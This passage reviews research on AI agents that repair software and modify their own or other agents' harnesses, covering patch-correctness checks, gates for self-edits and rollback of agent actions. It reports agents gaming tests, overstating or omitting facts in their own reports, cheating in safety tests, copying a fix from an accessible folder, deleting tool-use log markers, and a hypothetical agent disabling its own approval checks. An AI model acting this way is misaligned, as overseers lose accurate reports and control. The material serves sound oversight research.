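The tool helped the agent stop many more crashes but hardly changed how often its patches matched the developers' own. Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the extra successes only suppressed the crash. For example, some patches returned early from a function, and others replaced a bad value with a valid one so the program could continue. When the agent worked from the right files, it stopped fewer crashes but matched the developers more often, which also fits this explanation.

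Neither study tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Newer evidence from kernel developers is more encouraging. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wrote on November 8, 2026 that AI fixes had driven much of the work in the latest test release. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026), developers of BPF, one part of the kernel, now fix bugs faster than new reports arrive. Torvalds thought most other parts had not reached that point.

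These fixes still go through the kernel's usual review, so they show what AI and human reviewers achieve together. In August, people were still writing and submitting the patches while AI tools reviewed code, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. Reviewers also spend time on patches that are never accepted. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up the role because poor AI patches took too much time.

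AI now contributes many useful kernel fixes, but neither experiment supports letting an agent install one without a further check.

### Backporting, where a correct fix already exists

Backporting carries a fix from one version of a program to another, usually an older one. Bai and colleagues count it among the few mature kinds of automated kernel repair, because the original patch already shows the correct change and the tool only has to adapt it.

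How well tools adapt a security patch to an older version of a program depends on how much the two versions differ. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five tools on 634 cases. The highest success rate was 85.2% when the older version could take the patch unchanged, but only 24.0% when the patch needed restructuring.

One of the restructured cases was a Linux patch for the kernel of GrapheneOS, a phone operating system. The patch added a setting to a record that several functions share. GrapheneOS had no such record, so a tool would have had to pass the setting through a chain of four functions instead, and even the best one failed.

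Yang and colleagues were also able to check 45 of the cases by running tests and attempting exploits. PortGPT, an agent based on a language model, succeeded in 80% of them. Comparing its patches with the developers' own backports gave the same total but different results for two patches, so resemblance to a known fix is good but not conclusive evidence that a patch is correct.

An agent repairing a live service should therefore look for an existing fix before writing its own. A gate could reasonably require less evidence when the agent applies that fix unchanged, and much more when the agent has restructured the code.

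### A patch that passes its tests and is still wrong

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) give an example from the programming language PHP, whose `range` function makes a list that runs from one endpoint to another. The call `range(9.9, [])`, whose second endpoint is an empty list, caused a crash.

PHP identifies each type of data by a number: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for text and 7 for a list. The function added the type numbers of its two endpoints and treated both endpoints as text if the total reached 12. Two pieces of text add up to 12, but so do a decimal number and a list, and in that case the function tried to read non-text data as text.

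PHP's developers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch leaves the addition alone and reports an error, just before the text is read, unless both endpoints really are text. The two patches give these results:

| Check | Developers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|
| `range(9.9, [])` no longer crashes PHP | Pass | Pass |
| PHP's existing tests | Pass | Pass |
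| `range(9.9, '0')` counts down from 9.9 | Pass | Fail |

PHP lets programmers pass `range` a mix of numbers and text, and the function should treat the text `'0'` as the number 0. The defensive patch rejects such a call. If an agent installed the patch on a live server, any page that relied on such a call would stop working, even though the patch had passed every test available before the fix.

The developers added the last check in the table together with their fix. Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects where developers had also added tests with their fixes, and ran those tests on AI-written patches. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches (32.7%) failed the developers' tests. The older Claude Sonnet 4.0 did worse, with 43.7% of its crash-stopping patches failing.

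The projects' existing tests rarely flagged a problem. Opus 4.7 passed them in 94.6% of cases and Sonnet 4.0 in 97.3%, even though Opus wrote more patches that satisfied the developers. A developer's test can reject a reasonable design that the developer didn't choose, so the 32.7% figure measures disagreement with the developers and may overstate the share of wrong patches.

A success rate therefore means little without the definition of success. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 security flaws in Java programs. A patch counted as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's functional tests, a standard the defensive PHP patch would also have met. The agent also received the change that introduced each flaw, which someone investigating a live fault may not have.

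### What each kind of check can establish

Researchers who study patches use several kinds of evidence, and each supports a different claim:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | The behaviour they cover still works | Behaviour that nobody has tested |
| Replaying the crash | The known input no longer causes it | Other inputs, and features the patch has disabled |
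| Comparing behaviour before and after | The patch changed little on the inputs tried | Whether a difference is a mistake or the purpose of the fix |
| Proof | A stated property holds for every input the proof covers | Anything the specification leaves out |

Replaying a crash is most convincing when the crash stops with the patch and returns without it. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), researchers confirmed that an attack worked on the original program, failed after the patch, and worked again once they removed the patch. This rules out other reasons for the attack's failure. All 23 AI-written patches passed, but the researchers don't treat this as proof of general correctness, and only 11 of the patches were for an independent outside project.

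Bugs that depend on timing need repeated replays. Huang and colleagues replayed each kernel crash 25 times, because a single run without a crash could have been luck.

Comparing a patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix can reveal differences that tests miss. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study called PatchDiff, which examined 877 AI-written patches that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. Running all of the developers' available tests showed that 68 were wrong. Running the patches on generated inputs then showed that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix, including 215 that had passed all of the developers' tests.

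But a difference is not always an error. When the PatchDiff researchers inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Often nobody had specified what the program should do with the input.

PatchDiff also needs the developers' fix for comparison, which a gate judging a new repair doesn't have. The gate can instead compare how the program runs before and after the patch. PATCH-SIM, an older method that Wu and colleagues describe, does this on the assumption that a good patch changes the runs that used to fail more than the runs that used to pass. It caught 62 of 110 incorrect patches and kept all 29 correct ones. But it rejected 16 of 194 fixes written by developers, because a legitimate fix sometimes reorganises how the program runs.

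Rejecting good patches is also a problem. In another experiment in the review, researchers used generated tests to filter AI-written fixes. Nearly half of the fixes that passed were correct, but the filter rejected four out of five correct fixes. This may be acceptable for a routine improvement, since the agent can try again, but not during an outage, when every hour matters.

Proof gives the strongest evidence where a specification exists, but the kernel has few written rules to prove a patch against. A more practical step is to check a general property that every patch should preserve. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that checks only for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 incorrect patches without a description of what the programs were meant to do. Opad would have accepted the defensive PHP patch, which causes neither crashes nor memory errors.

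For a live service, a gate could combine the less demanding checks by running the existing tests, replaying the fault with and without the patch, and comparing the old and new versions on a sample of recent requests. It would then show a person any unexplained differences. In the PHP case, this would expose the mistake if the sample included a call like `range(9.9, '0')`.

### Evidence that comes from the agent itself

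An agent usually explains its change and often supplies tests for it, but the explanation and tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. For example, an agent that mistakenly restricts `range` to text will probably also write a test confirming that `range` rejects numbers.

Agents can also learn to satisfy tests without solving the problem. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 programming tasks in which agents' patches were checked against AI-generated tests, and those that passed were checked against hidden tests. Of the patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated tests, 21.8% failed the hidden ones. After the agent revised its code in response to the generated tests, more patches passed them, but the share of those that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5%. Revision added a net 8 patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the generated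 ones.

Models' written reports can also be unreliable. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results. The task was research rather than software repair, but an engineer who approves a fix based on its AI-written summary also relies on a model's account of its own work.

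A report can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that in two tests the new models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced the problem. If an agent repairing a database didn't mention that its test data was missing, an approver might wrongly believe that it had tested the repair.

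Some agents cheat, and the rate varies widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 test scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These are safety tests, so the rates may differ in ordinary work, but an operator who changes the model behind an agent can't assume its reports are as reliable as before.

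OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in a simulation and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a gate still can't determine from a single report whether that report is honest, so it should run the checks itself and use the agent's account mainly to decide where to look.

The agent must also be unable to reach the checks. Wu and colleagues mention an early repair experiment on PHP in which the patched version was used to help evaluate its own tests. Le and colleagues once gave an agent access to a folder that held the developers' fix. The agent opened the folder at the start and then made edits identical to that fix. The result counted as a success but did not show whether the agent could repair the bug.

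### Twice the output and no more reverts

Evidence from ordinary work looks more favorable than the experimental results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise.

This is evidence that faster work need not be much worse. But if the number of changes doubles and the share reverted stays the same, the number of reverted changes also doubles. Where each one disrupts a live service, the operator has twice as many disruptions to deal with.

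A revert rate also counts only mistakes that someone noticed, traced to a particular change, and handled by withdrawing that change. Developers often write another fix instead. Bai and colleagues describe a kernel patch that was meant to keep a network object in memory while other code was using it. The patch didn't allow for connections that have no such object. A later patch added the missing condition and kept the rest, so a count of reverts would not include this mistake.

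At least 4.1% of the 6,946 kernel fixes that Bai and colleagues studied repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. To measure how reliable an agent's changes are, an operator should therefore count follow-up fixes and related incidents as well as reverts. A sample of changes that drew no complaints is also worth inspecting, since a feature that few people use can stay broken for months.

### The cost of waiting for a better fix

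Checks take time, and a flaw remains open to attack until someone fixes it. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a similarly steep rise for the Linux kernel.

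Fixes have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to search for flaws, and Bai and colleagues report that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 bugs it first sent them. VulnCheck later counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

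Anyone with a similar model might find the same flaws. From this point of view, an AI-written fix should be compared with the unpatched program, which is known to be unsafe, rather than with the patch a good developer would write in a month. The defensive PHP patch would break some pages, but an owner whose server was under attack through that bug might gladly accept it. Delay also harms users when no attacker is involved, because they lose access to a failing service until it is repaired.

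Le and colleagues, by contrast, consider a patch that only silences a symptom worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying flaw. Their objection is strongest when everyone treats the patch as final, and is much weaker if the owner knows that the patch is temporary and keeps the bug report open.

The great majority of fixes can wait for ordinary checks, because attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to the same VulnCheck figures. That share has stayed roughly level while the total has doubled, so the number of urgent cases has also grown, to around 1,400 this year.

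Skipping review would also save less time than one might expect. The median kernel bug in Bai and colleagues' data took 35 days to fix. For the bugs whose history they could follow in full, they divided the delay into stages:

| Stage | Average share of the delay |
|---|---|
| From the first crash to the first proposed patch | 51% |
| Revising the patch | 4% |
| Other review and acceptance | 11% |
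| From acceptance until syzbot confirmed the fix | 35% |

Dropping review and revision altogether would cut the delay by about 15% on average. An agent that investigates a crash and drafts a patch within an hour could cut it by much more, and a person could still read the patch before it took effect. Reviewers could then receive more drafts than they can read, so automatic checks should run first and reject the weak ones.

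Software publishers are already speeding up the later stages. Canonical has moved its stable Ubuntu releases to a two-week update cycle because AI finds so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

For the few flaws that can't wait, an owner could let an agent install a stopgap with less evidence than usual. Stopgaps that block the dangerous request or switch off the affected feature are the safest, because their worst effect is usually a loss of service that people notice. The agent should apply the stopgap to a small share of machines first. The permission should expire on a set date, so that somebody has to replace the stopgap with a proper fix or decide to keep it.

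## Experiments with agents that change themselves or other agents

A change to an agent's own instructions affects all its later tasks, so a test of the change has to include kinds of task the agent already handled well. Researchers have begun to run such tests, mostly on benchmarks rather than in live services.

### A gate for an agent's own rules

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues tested a gate that decides which rules an agent may keep. Their system scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 after every turn. If the score stays below 0.5 for ten turns with no real gain, or drops more than 0.15 from its best, the system leaves the agent a notice. The agent can then review what went wrong and write itself a rule, such as "check a file's path before deleting anything". The agent cannot edit the gate, the scores or the stored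 sessions.

The new rule applies while the gate is testing it, because otherwise the test would measure nothing. The gate picks up to three earlier sessions with the same kind of failure, and up to two "protected" sessions in which some part of the work went well. The agent repeats each session with the new rule, and the system scores it again on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools. The gate keeps the rule if both of these conditions hold:

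- On at least one failed session, the measure that the rule was meant to improve rises by 0.05 or more.
- On every replayed session, no measure falls by 0.05 or more.

A fall outweighs any improvement, so the gate rejects a rule that raises its target by 0.30 and lowers something else by 0.05.

When replay is impossible or still inconclusive after three attempts, the gate monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 5 percentage points. This trial doesn't check whether the rule has damaged anything else.

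### Rules that fixed one thing and damaged another

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, with and without the system, which gave 16 pairs of runs. The tasks involved everyday apps, a command line, and customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replay settled 803 of the proposals:

| Result on replay | Rules | Decision |
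|---|---|---|
| The target improved and nothing else got worse | 420 | Keep |
| The target improved but something that had worked got worse | 211 | Reject |
| The target did not improve | 172 | Reject |

The 211 rules are 55% of the 383 that the gate rejected on replay. A gate that checked only the target would have kept 631 rules, a third of which would have damaged something. In one case, task completion fell by 0.60.

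The true share of harmful rules could be higher, because the gate replayed at most two protected sessions at a time and didn't select them for relevance to the rule. It also stored only sessions in which something had failed, and protected the parts that had gone well, so it never tested tasks that the agent had always completed without trouble.

It could also be lower, because a model may do the same task differently each time, so a fall of 0.05 can be chance. Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a second replay would have given the same verdict. Language models also did much of the scoring and made mistakes. During development, 14% of a sample of their explanations blamed agents for using the system's own tools, until the researchers corrected the scoring instructions.

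The weaker trial decided the other 1,503 proposals, and about two thirds of the rules the agents kept had passed that trial. On the command-line tasks, where replay would have required rebuilding the whole environment, the gate kept all 70 proposed rules. Replay rejected almost half of the rules it decided, so a gate without stored cases to replay probably lets many harmful rules through.

### Did the gate make the agents better?

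Agents with the system had a higher average score in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. In the largest comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on 166 app tasks rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The system raised the total cost by 72%, and tasks took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the gate, because the agents without it couldn't write lasting rules either. Tayebati and colleagues identify the missing experiment, in which agents write rules in the same way but each rule takes effect untested. They have not run it. An agent that kept a harmful rule might notice the damage and write a better one, or the damage might be minor. The 211 rejections are therefore good evidence that agents often propose harmful rules, but not that this gate is worth using.

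The researchers also assumed that the agent wasn't trying to bypass the gate, and they measured only performance. For example, a rule could tell a support agent to speed up its work by copying customer records to an outside service and still pass every replay. Limits on permissions, such as those in L3M, would have to block it.

### Six reminders

Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In the app tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent started 0.017 ahead of the unmodified version but was 0.016 behind by the last quarter of the run. By then, the average number of active rules, each of which had passed the gate, had grown from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or their growing number may have distracted the model, and the data can't separate these explanations. Such data were available for five runs, including this one, and in three of them the advantage grew over time.

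In *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 edits the harness of a second agent over several rounds, and a gate is supposed to reject any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. In a test of customer service for a telephone company, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second agent, Opus added another reminder to Sonnet's instructions five rounds in a row.

Success rose from 89.5% to 100% after three reminders, then fell to 94.7% after the fifth as the newer reminders began to conflict with the older ones. After the sixth, it fell to 80.7%. The system's review stage had noted that the first five reminders were all of the same kind, but approved the sixth because most of the earlier predictions had come true. Two rounds later, the system had replaced the reminders with a structural change, and performance recovered.

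The gate missed the earlier damage because of how it counted success. The agent tried each task twice, and the task counted as solved if either attempt worked. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance that the task counts as solved is 1 − (1 − *p*)²:

| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance that the task counts as solved |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% |

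An edit that lowered the chance of solving a task from 90% to 70% would triple the failures that users see, yet the gate would still record the task as solved nine times out of ten. After a few such edits, many tasks would be close to failing, and one more edit could make them fail together.

The same thing happened more slowly on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of research. GPT-5.4 began at 73.8%, never improved on that, and had fallen to 49.5% by round 15. In another run, the system kept several versions of the harness, sent each task to the version that had done best on similar ones, and tested each edit only on the tasks that the edited version handled. That run ended at 87.4%. But *HarnessX* measures success on the same tasks the system used to choose its edits, so the agents may do worse on new ones.

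### How small losses add up

Suppose a gate allows any loss below 0.05 and compares each new version of an agent with the one before it. The agent scores 0.90 on some kind of task, and each edit costs 0.04:

| Edits so far | Score | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

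Every edit passes, but after five edits the agent has lost a total of 0.20. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues prove more generally that the total loss on an earlier kind of task can be as large as the sum of all the losses allowed since.

A gate can stop this drift by comparing each version's score with the best so far. In the table, this would block the second edit. Tayebati and colleagues' gate does something similar by comparing each replay with the score recorded when the session was stored, but this protects only the sessions that the gate replays.

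A gate that tests rules one at a time doesn't find conflicts between them. Suppose one rule tells a support agent to confirm a customer's identity before every refund, and another tells it to ask no more than one question. Each rule works alone, but with both active the agent can't help a customer who has also forgotten to give an order number, because it would need to ask a second question. Seventy rules form 2,415 pairs, far too many to test separately, so the gate should test each new rule with all the others active and regularly rerun all stored cases.

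Tayebati and colleagues' system has a check of this kind, but it missed the decline with GPT-5.6 Luna. The check replayed only sessions with a recorded failure and tested for a fall of at least 0.05 in a single case, whereas the decline was a smaller average loss over all the tasks. The check should therefore also replay ordinary successful tasks and compare averages as well as individual cases.

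*ModularRSI* (2026) describes a system that improves the parts of a harness separately, then spends another round looking for conflicts between them. The system checks each separate update much less thoroughly. After static checks and a review of the changed code, it runs two randomly chosen tasks to see whether the harness crashes or breaks its protocol, but two tasks would reveal few losses in performance.

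Small changes can also add up to a loss of control. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool write access, and then switches off the approval requirement for that tool. The paper calls this progressive envelope degradation and recommends recording every important change to a harness during a run. It is a thought experiment, but it shows why a gate has to compare the agent's current permissions and checks, as well as its scores, with the original ones.

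### From proof to statistics

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter condition in 2003. His Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would be more useful than keeping its current code and continuing to search for a better rewrite. Wu, Yin and colleagues point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) that the design can handle uncertainty. The difficulty is modeling a complex learning system accurately enough, and then proving the required result about it.

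*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaced the proof required by the original Godel machine with tests. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, lets them modify themselves, and scores the results. One experiment was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent removed the markers in its log that showed when it had used a tool, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check for false claims relied on those markers, so the agent scored highly without solving the problem.

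The agents cheated in this way less often when the researchers hid the checking code from them. Hiding the code isn't enough, though, if an agent can edit the records that the code reads.

Wu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the gate accepts a change only on statistical evidence from fresh tests. Repeated testing makes mistaken acceptances more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, an agent that proposes 20 useless changes has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. Their gate therefore spreads a total error allowance of 5% over all the tests, however many there are. Test number *k* gets 0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third.

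One experiment tested a statistical gate for accepting changes on a small numerical calculation, where the true effect of every change was known. In 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs, a quick check on eight examples accepted at least one change that didn't help. The statistical gate accepted none, but it needed almost nine times as many tests. When the calculation had to be more accurate, the quick check made no mistakes either, so the extra tests had no benefit.

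In one run with an image classifier, a second round of training seemed to improve accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on the images used to choose it. The gain disappeared on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate set of images, so the gate kept the earlier version.

### The price of certainty

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out when a change is worth keeping overall. If an agent already succeeds at most tasks, a small loss on those tasks can cancel the gain from fixing failures. For example, if an agent fails 20% of its tasks and a change fixes a quarter of those, the gain is 5 percentage points. An average loss of 6.25% on the other 80% would cancel it.

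They also tested how many good changes a careful gate rejects. A model produced 288 modifications to a harness that solves data-science problems, and a gate tested them on 48 tasks in each of four settings. It accepted two. On separate tasks, about a third of the 288 seemed to meet the researchers' target of a 5-percentage-point gain from tasks that had failed, with limited change elsewhere. Those estimates are rough, but further runs confirmed that one rejected modification improved overall performance on the separate tasks by at least 5.5 points. The gate had estimated that modification's gain from failed tasks at 14.6 points, but with so few tests the lower confidence bound was only 3.8.

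Wei, Guan and colleagues give a formula for how many tests would be enough. If a gate compares *K* candidates in each of *T* rounds on *m* fresh tasks per round, then with probability 1 − *δ* every true change in average loss is no worse than the measured one by more than

√(2 ln(*KT*/*δ*) / *m*).

For five candidates in each of 20 rounds, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, the formula requires about 6,100 fresh tasks per round. Tayebati and colleagues' gate replayed at most five sessions. The formula covers the worst case, and more efficient statistical methods would need fewer tasks, but still far more than the gate used.

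The tasks also have to be new each time. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that edits raised one model's success rate from 18.0% to 36.7% and another's from 46.1% to 57.0%. Wei, Guan and colleagues point out that the method selects its edits with the same held-out tasks each time, so the edits may suit those tasks in particular.

As an agent improves, confirming that a change has made it better takes more tests. Cai and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of tests needed grows at least in proportion to 1/*u*, where *u* is the distance from a perfect score. An agent at 99% would need at least ten times as many tests as one at 90%, because the possible gains are smaller. Few operators will run that many tests for every routine edit. They could accept weaker evidence for changes that are easy to reverse and reserve extensive testing for changes that affect many tasks.

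### When one agent changes another

One model can write useful changes for another. On simulated household tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's edits raised the best success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 83.6% to 94.8%, of GPT-5.4 from 76.9% to 97.8%, and of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 53.0% to 97.0%.

The evidence for an edit has to come from the agent being edited, and a score alone can mislead. In one run on the GAIA benchmark, an edit raised Sonnet's success rate from 74.8% to 79.6%. Records of its work showed that most of the newly solved tasks were real improvements, but some passed only because their answers fitted patterns in the automatic marking. A gate based only on the score would have counted them all as progress.

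The Darwin Gödel Machine showed why neither agent should be able to edit the records of tool calls. A harness often does its own logging, so it is safest to record these calls outside both harnesses.

Having the same model review its own edits may not help much. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared their four-stage process, which has a separate review stage, with a single agent doing the whole job. The four-stage process scored 87.4% on GAIA and the single agent scored 86.4%, a difference well within chance. They measured accuracy rather than safety, but the reviewer also failed to catch the telephone company's sixth reminder. Some systems also ask a person to approve the new version.

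### Changes that arrive during a task

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about timing, because the agent restarts each task after a change. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, however, a rule that the agent writes in one turn can apply in the next. But the gate replays each session with the rule in force from the beginning, so it doesn't test what happens when a rule takes effect partway through.

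Other agents also change while they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces functions in its own running program, and Live-SWE-Agent, which makes itself new tools while it repairs software. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers still evaluate such agents largely by whether they complete individual tasks. This doesn't separate the effect of a new tool from the effect of switching to it at a bad moment.

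*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) recounts how Anthropic handled updates to Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for information. An update could reach agents in the middle of their work, so the company kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic across gradually. This rolling upgrade works as long as both versions can use any memory or files they share. Anthropic's account describes the practice but doesn't measure how many failures it prevented.

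Nobody appears to have run timing tests on agents like those that Hayden and colleagues ran on servers.

### From one agent to a group

A change that works for one agent may not work for another. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 programming tasks with one harness and 12% with another, so a test result applies to the combination of model and harness. The edits that *Self-Harness* kept were also specific to the model and the kind of task.

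Agents that work together can fail in ways that don't appear when each runs alone. Suppose a support agent learns to send unclear refund requests to a billing agent, and the billing agent learns to send them back. Each agent could pass its own tests, but the customer would never get an answer.

Sharing rules across a company carries another risk. Wei, Guan and colleagues warn that a faulty procedure can make many agents go wrong in the same way, so agents checking each other's work don't notice. A workaround that is harmless in one team may also spread to a team whose agents have wider permissions. They argue by analogy with organisations that all rely on the same algorithm, and offer no experiment of their own.

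No experiment seems to have measured what happens when a group of interacting agents adopts a change that was accepted based on one agent's tests. An operator who wants to share a rule should therefore retest it for each model and harness, include tasks that agents pass to one another, and give the rule to a few agents before the rest.

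## Experiments on undoing what an agent did

Some harmful changes will pass any gate, so an operator also needs a way to undo them. A complete rollback would restore the earlier state of the code, the data the code changed, the agent's memory of what it did, and anything the change affected outside the machine.

Old code is usually the easiest to restore, because the operator can reinstall it from a saved release. An agent's working memory is mostly the text of its conversation, and *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that a harness can always cut this text back to an earlier point. Data is harder to restore because people keep adding to it as they use the service. Effects outside the machine are the hardest to undo.

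### Data that the old version can't read

For example, a clinic's booking app might store each appointment time as a whole number, such as 14. A new version allows half hours and stores times as text, such as "14:30", so its state transformer turns 14 into "14:00". Two days after the update, the operator finds a serious bug in the new version and wants the old one back.

If the operator reinstalls only the old code, it will find text where it expects a number, and fail. The operator could also restore a copy of the database from before the update, or run a reverse transformer that keeps only the hour:

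| Appointment | Time in the new version | After restoring the copy | After converting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who booked before the update | 14:00 | 14 | 14 |
| Ben, who booked after it | 14:30 | Missing | 14 |
| Chloe, who booked after it | 16:00 | Missing | 16 |

Restoring the copy loses two appointments. Converting the data back keeps all three but gives Ben the same time as Ana. No reverse transformer can prevent this, because the old format does not store minutes.

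The developer could have planned for a rollback by leaving the hour in its original column and adding a separate column for the minutes. The old code would then read the hour and ignore the minutes. Ben would still appear at 14, but his minutes would stay in the database until a corrected version could use them. A gate can encourage this by rejecting any update that deletes or overwrites old data in the same step that introduces the new code. The deletion can wait until nobody expects to return to the old code.

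### Undoing a change without losing later work

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, showed that a rollback can appear to succeed and still lose data. In one experiment, a tool for agents created a database table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the tool's action and returned the database to its original state, but it also erased the other person's row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have passed.

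They also compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after a colleague had edited the same file. The results were the same for all four test files:

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved file | Restore it only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Nothing changed | Agent's edit removed, colleague's edit kept |
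| On the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Nothing changed | Nothing changed |

Where nothing changed, a person has to decide what to keep. The edits came one after another, so the experiment doesn't cover an edit that arrives during the undo.

Git rollbacks can fail in a similar way. A command that removes the latest commit correctly undid the agent's work when the agent had made that commit. After a colleague added another commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. An operator testing a rollback should therefore add legitimate work after the agent's change and check that the rollback preserves it.

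### Classes of action

Several groups proposed in 2026 that a gate should treat an agent's action according to how easily someone could undo it. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes:

| Class | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a database | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a known fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
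| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a document to people outside the company | Never act alone |

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, with no separate class for actions that are hard to recover from. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that are always reversible from those that are reversible only while some condition holds, such as making a booking that can be cancelled for free for a day.

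An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as on the tool. Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable only if the system has recorded the full earlier state, the agent can restore that state without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Closing a browser tab, for example, can fall into different classes. When they reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a simple form came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

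They assigned draft classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. These labels are uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. The reviewed ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were more serious for 67. Their software treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible, which is a sensible default when ratings differ this much.

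POLAR uses such classes to decide which actions to block. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, using a hand-written list of which tool reverses which. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If that score is below 0.80, POLAR blocks the action. A plan that combines a reversible seat change with an irreversible cancellation would therefore score 0.

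In simulated customer service for an airline, POLAR raised the average task score of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. It lowered the scores of the two models that had scored highest without it. In simulated customer service for a shop, it lowered the scores of five models. It helped in eight of the 18 combinations of model and type of business. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. Kang and colleagues also stress that finding an undo sequence doesn't prove that it would work.

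### Compensating actions

A compensating action, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email or cancelling a ticket for a fee, usually leaves part of the original effect in place. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counts a double charge as an error even after a refund, because the second charge still happened.

Zhai and colleagues argue that better models can't remove this cost. If an agent has booked a ticket the user no longer wants, any plan has to include the cancellation fee. Developers can reduce the cost by giving agents tools that let them cancel actions, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

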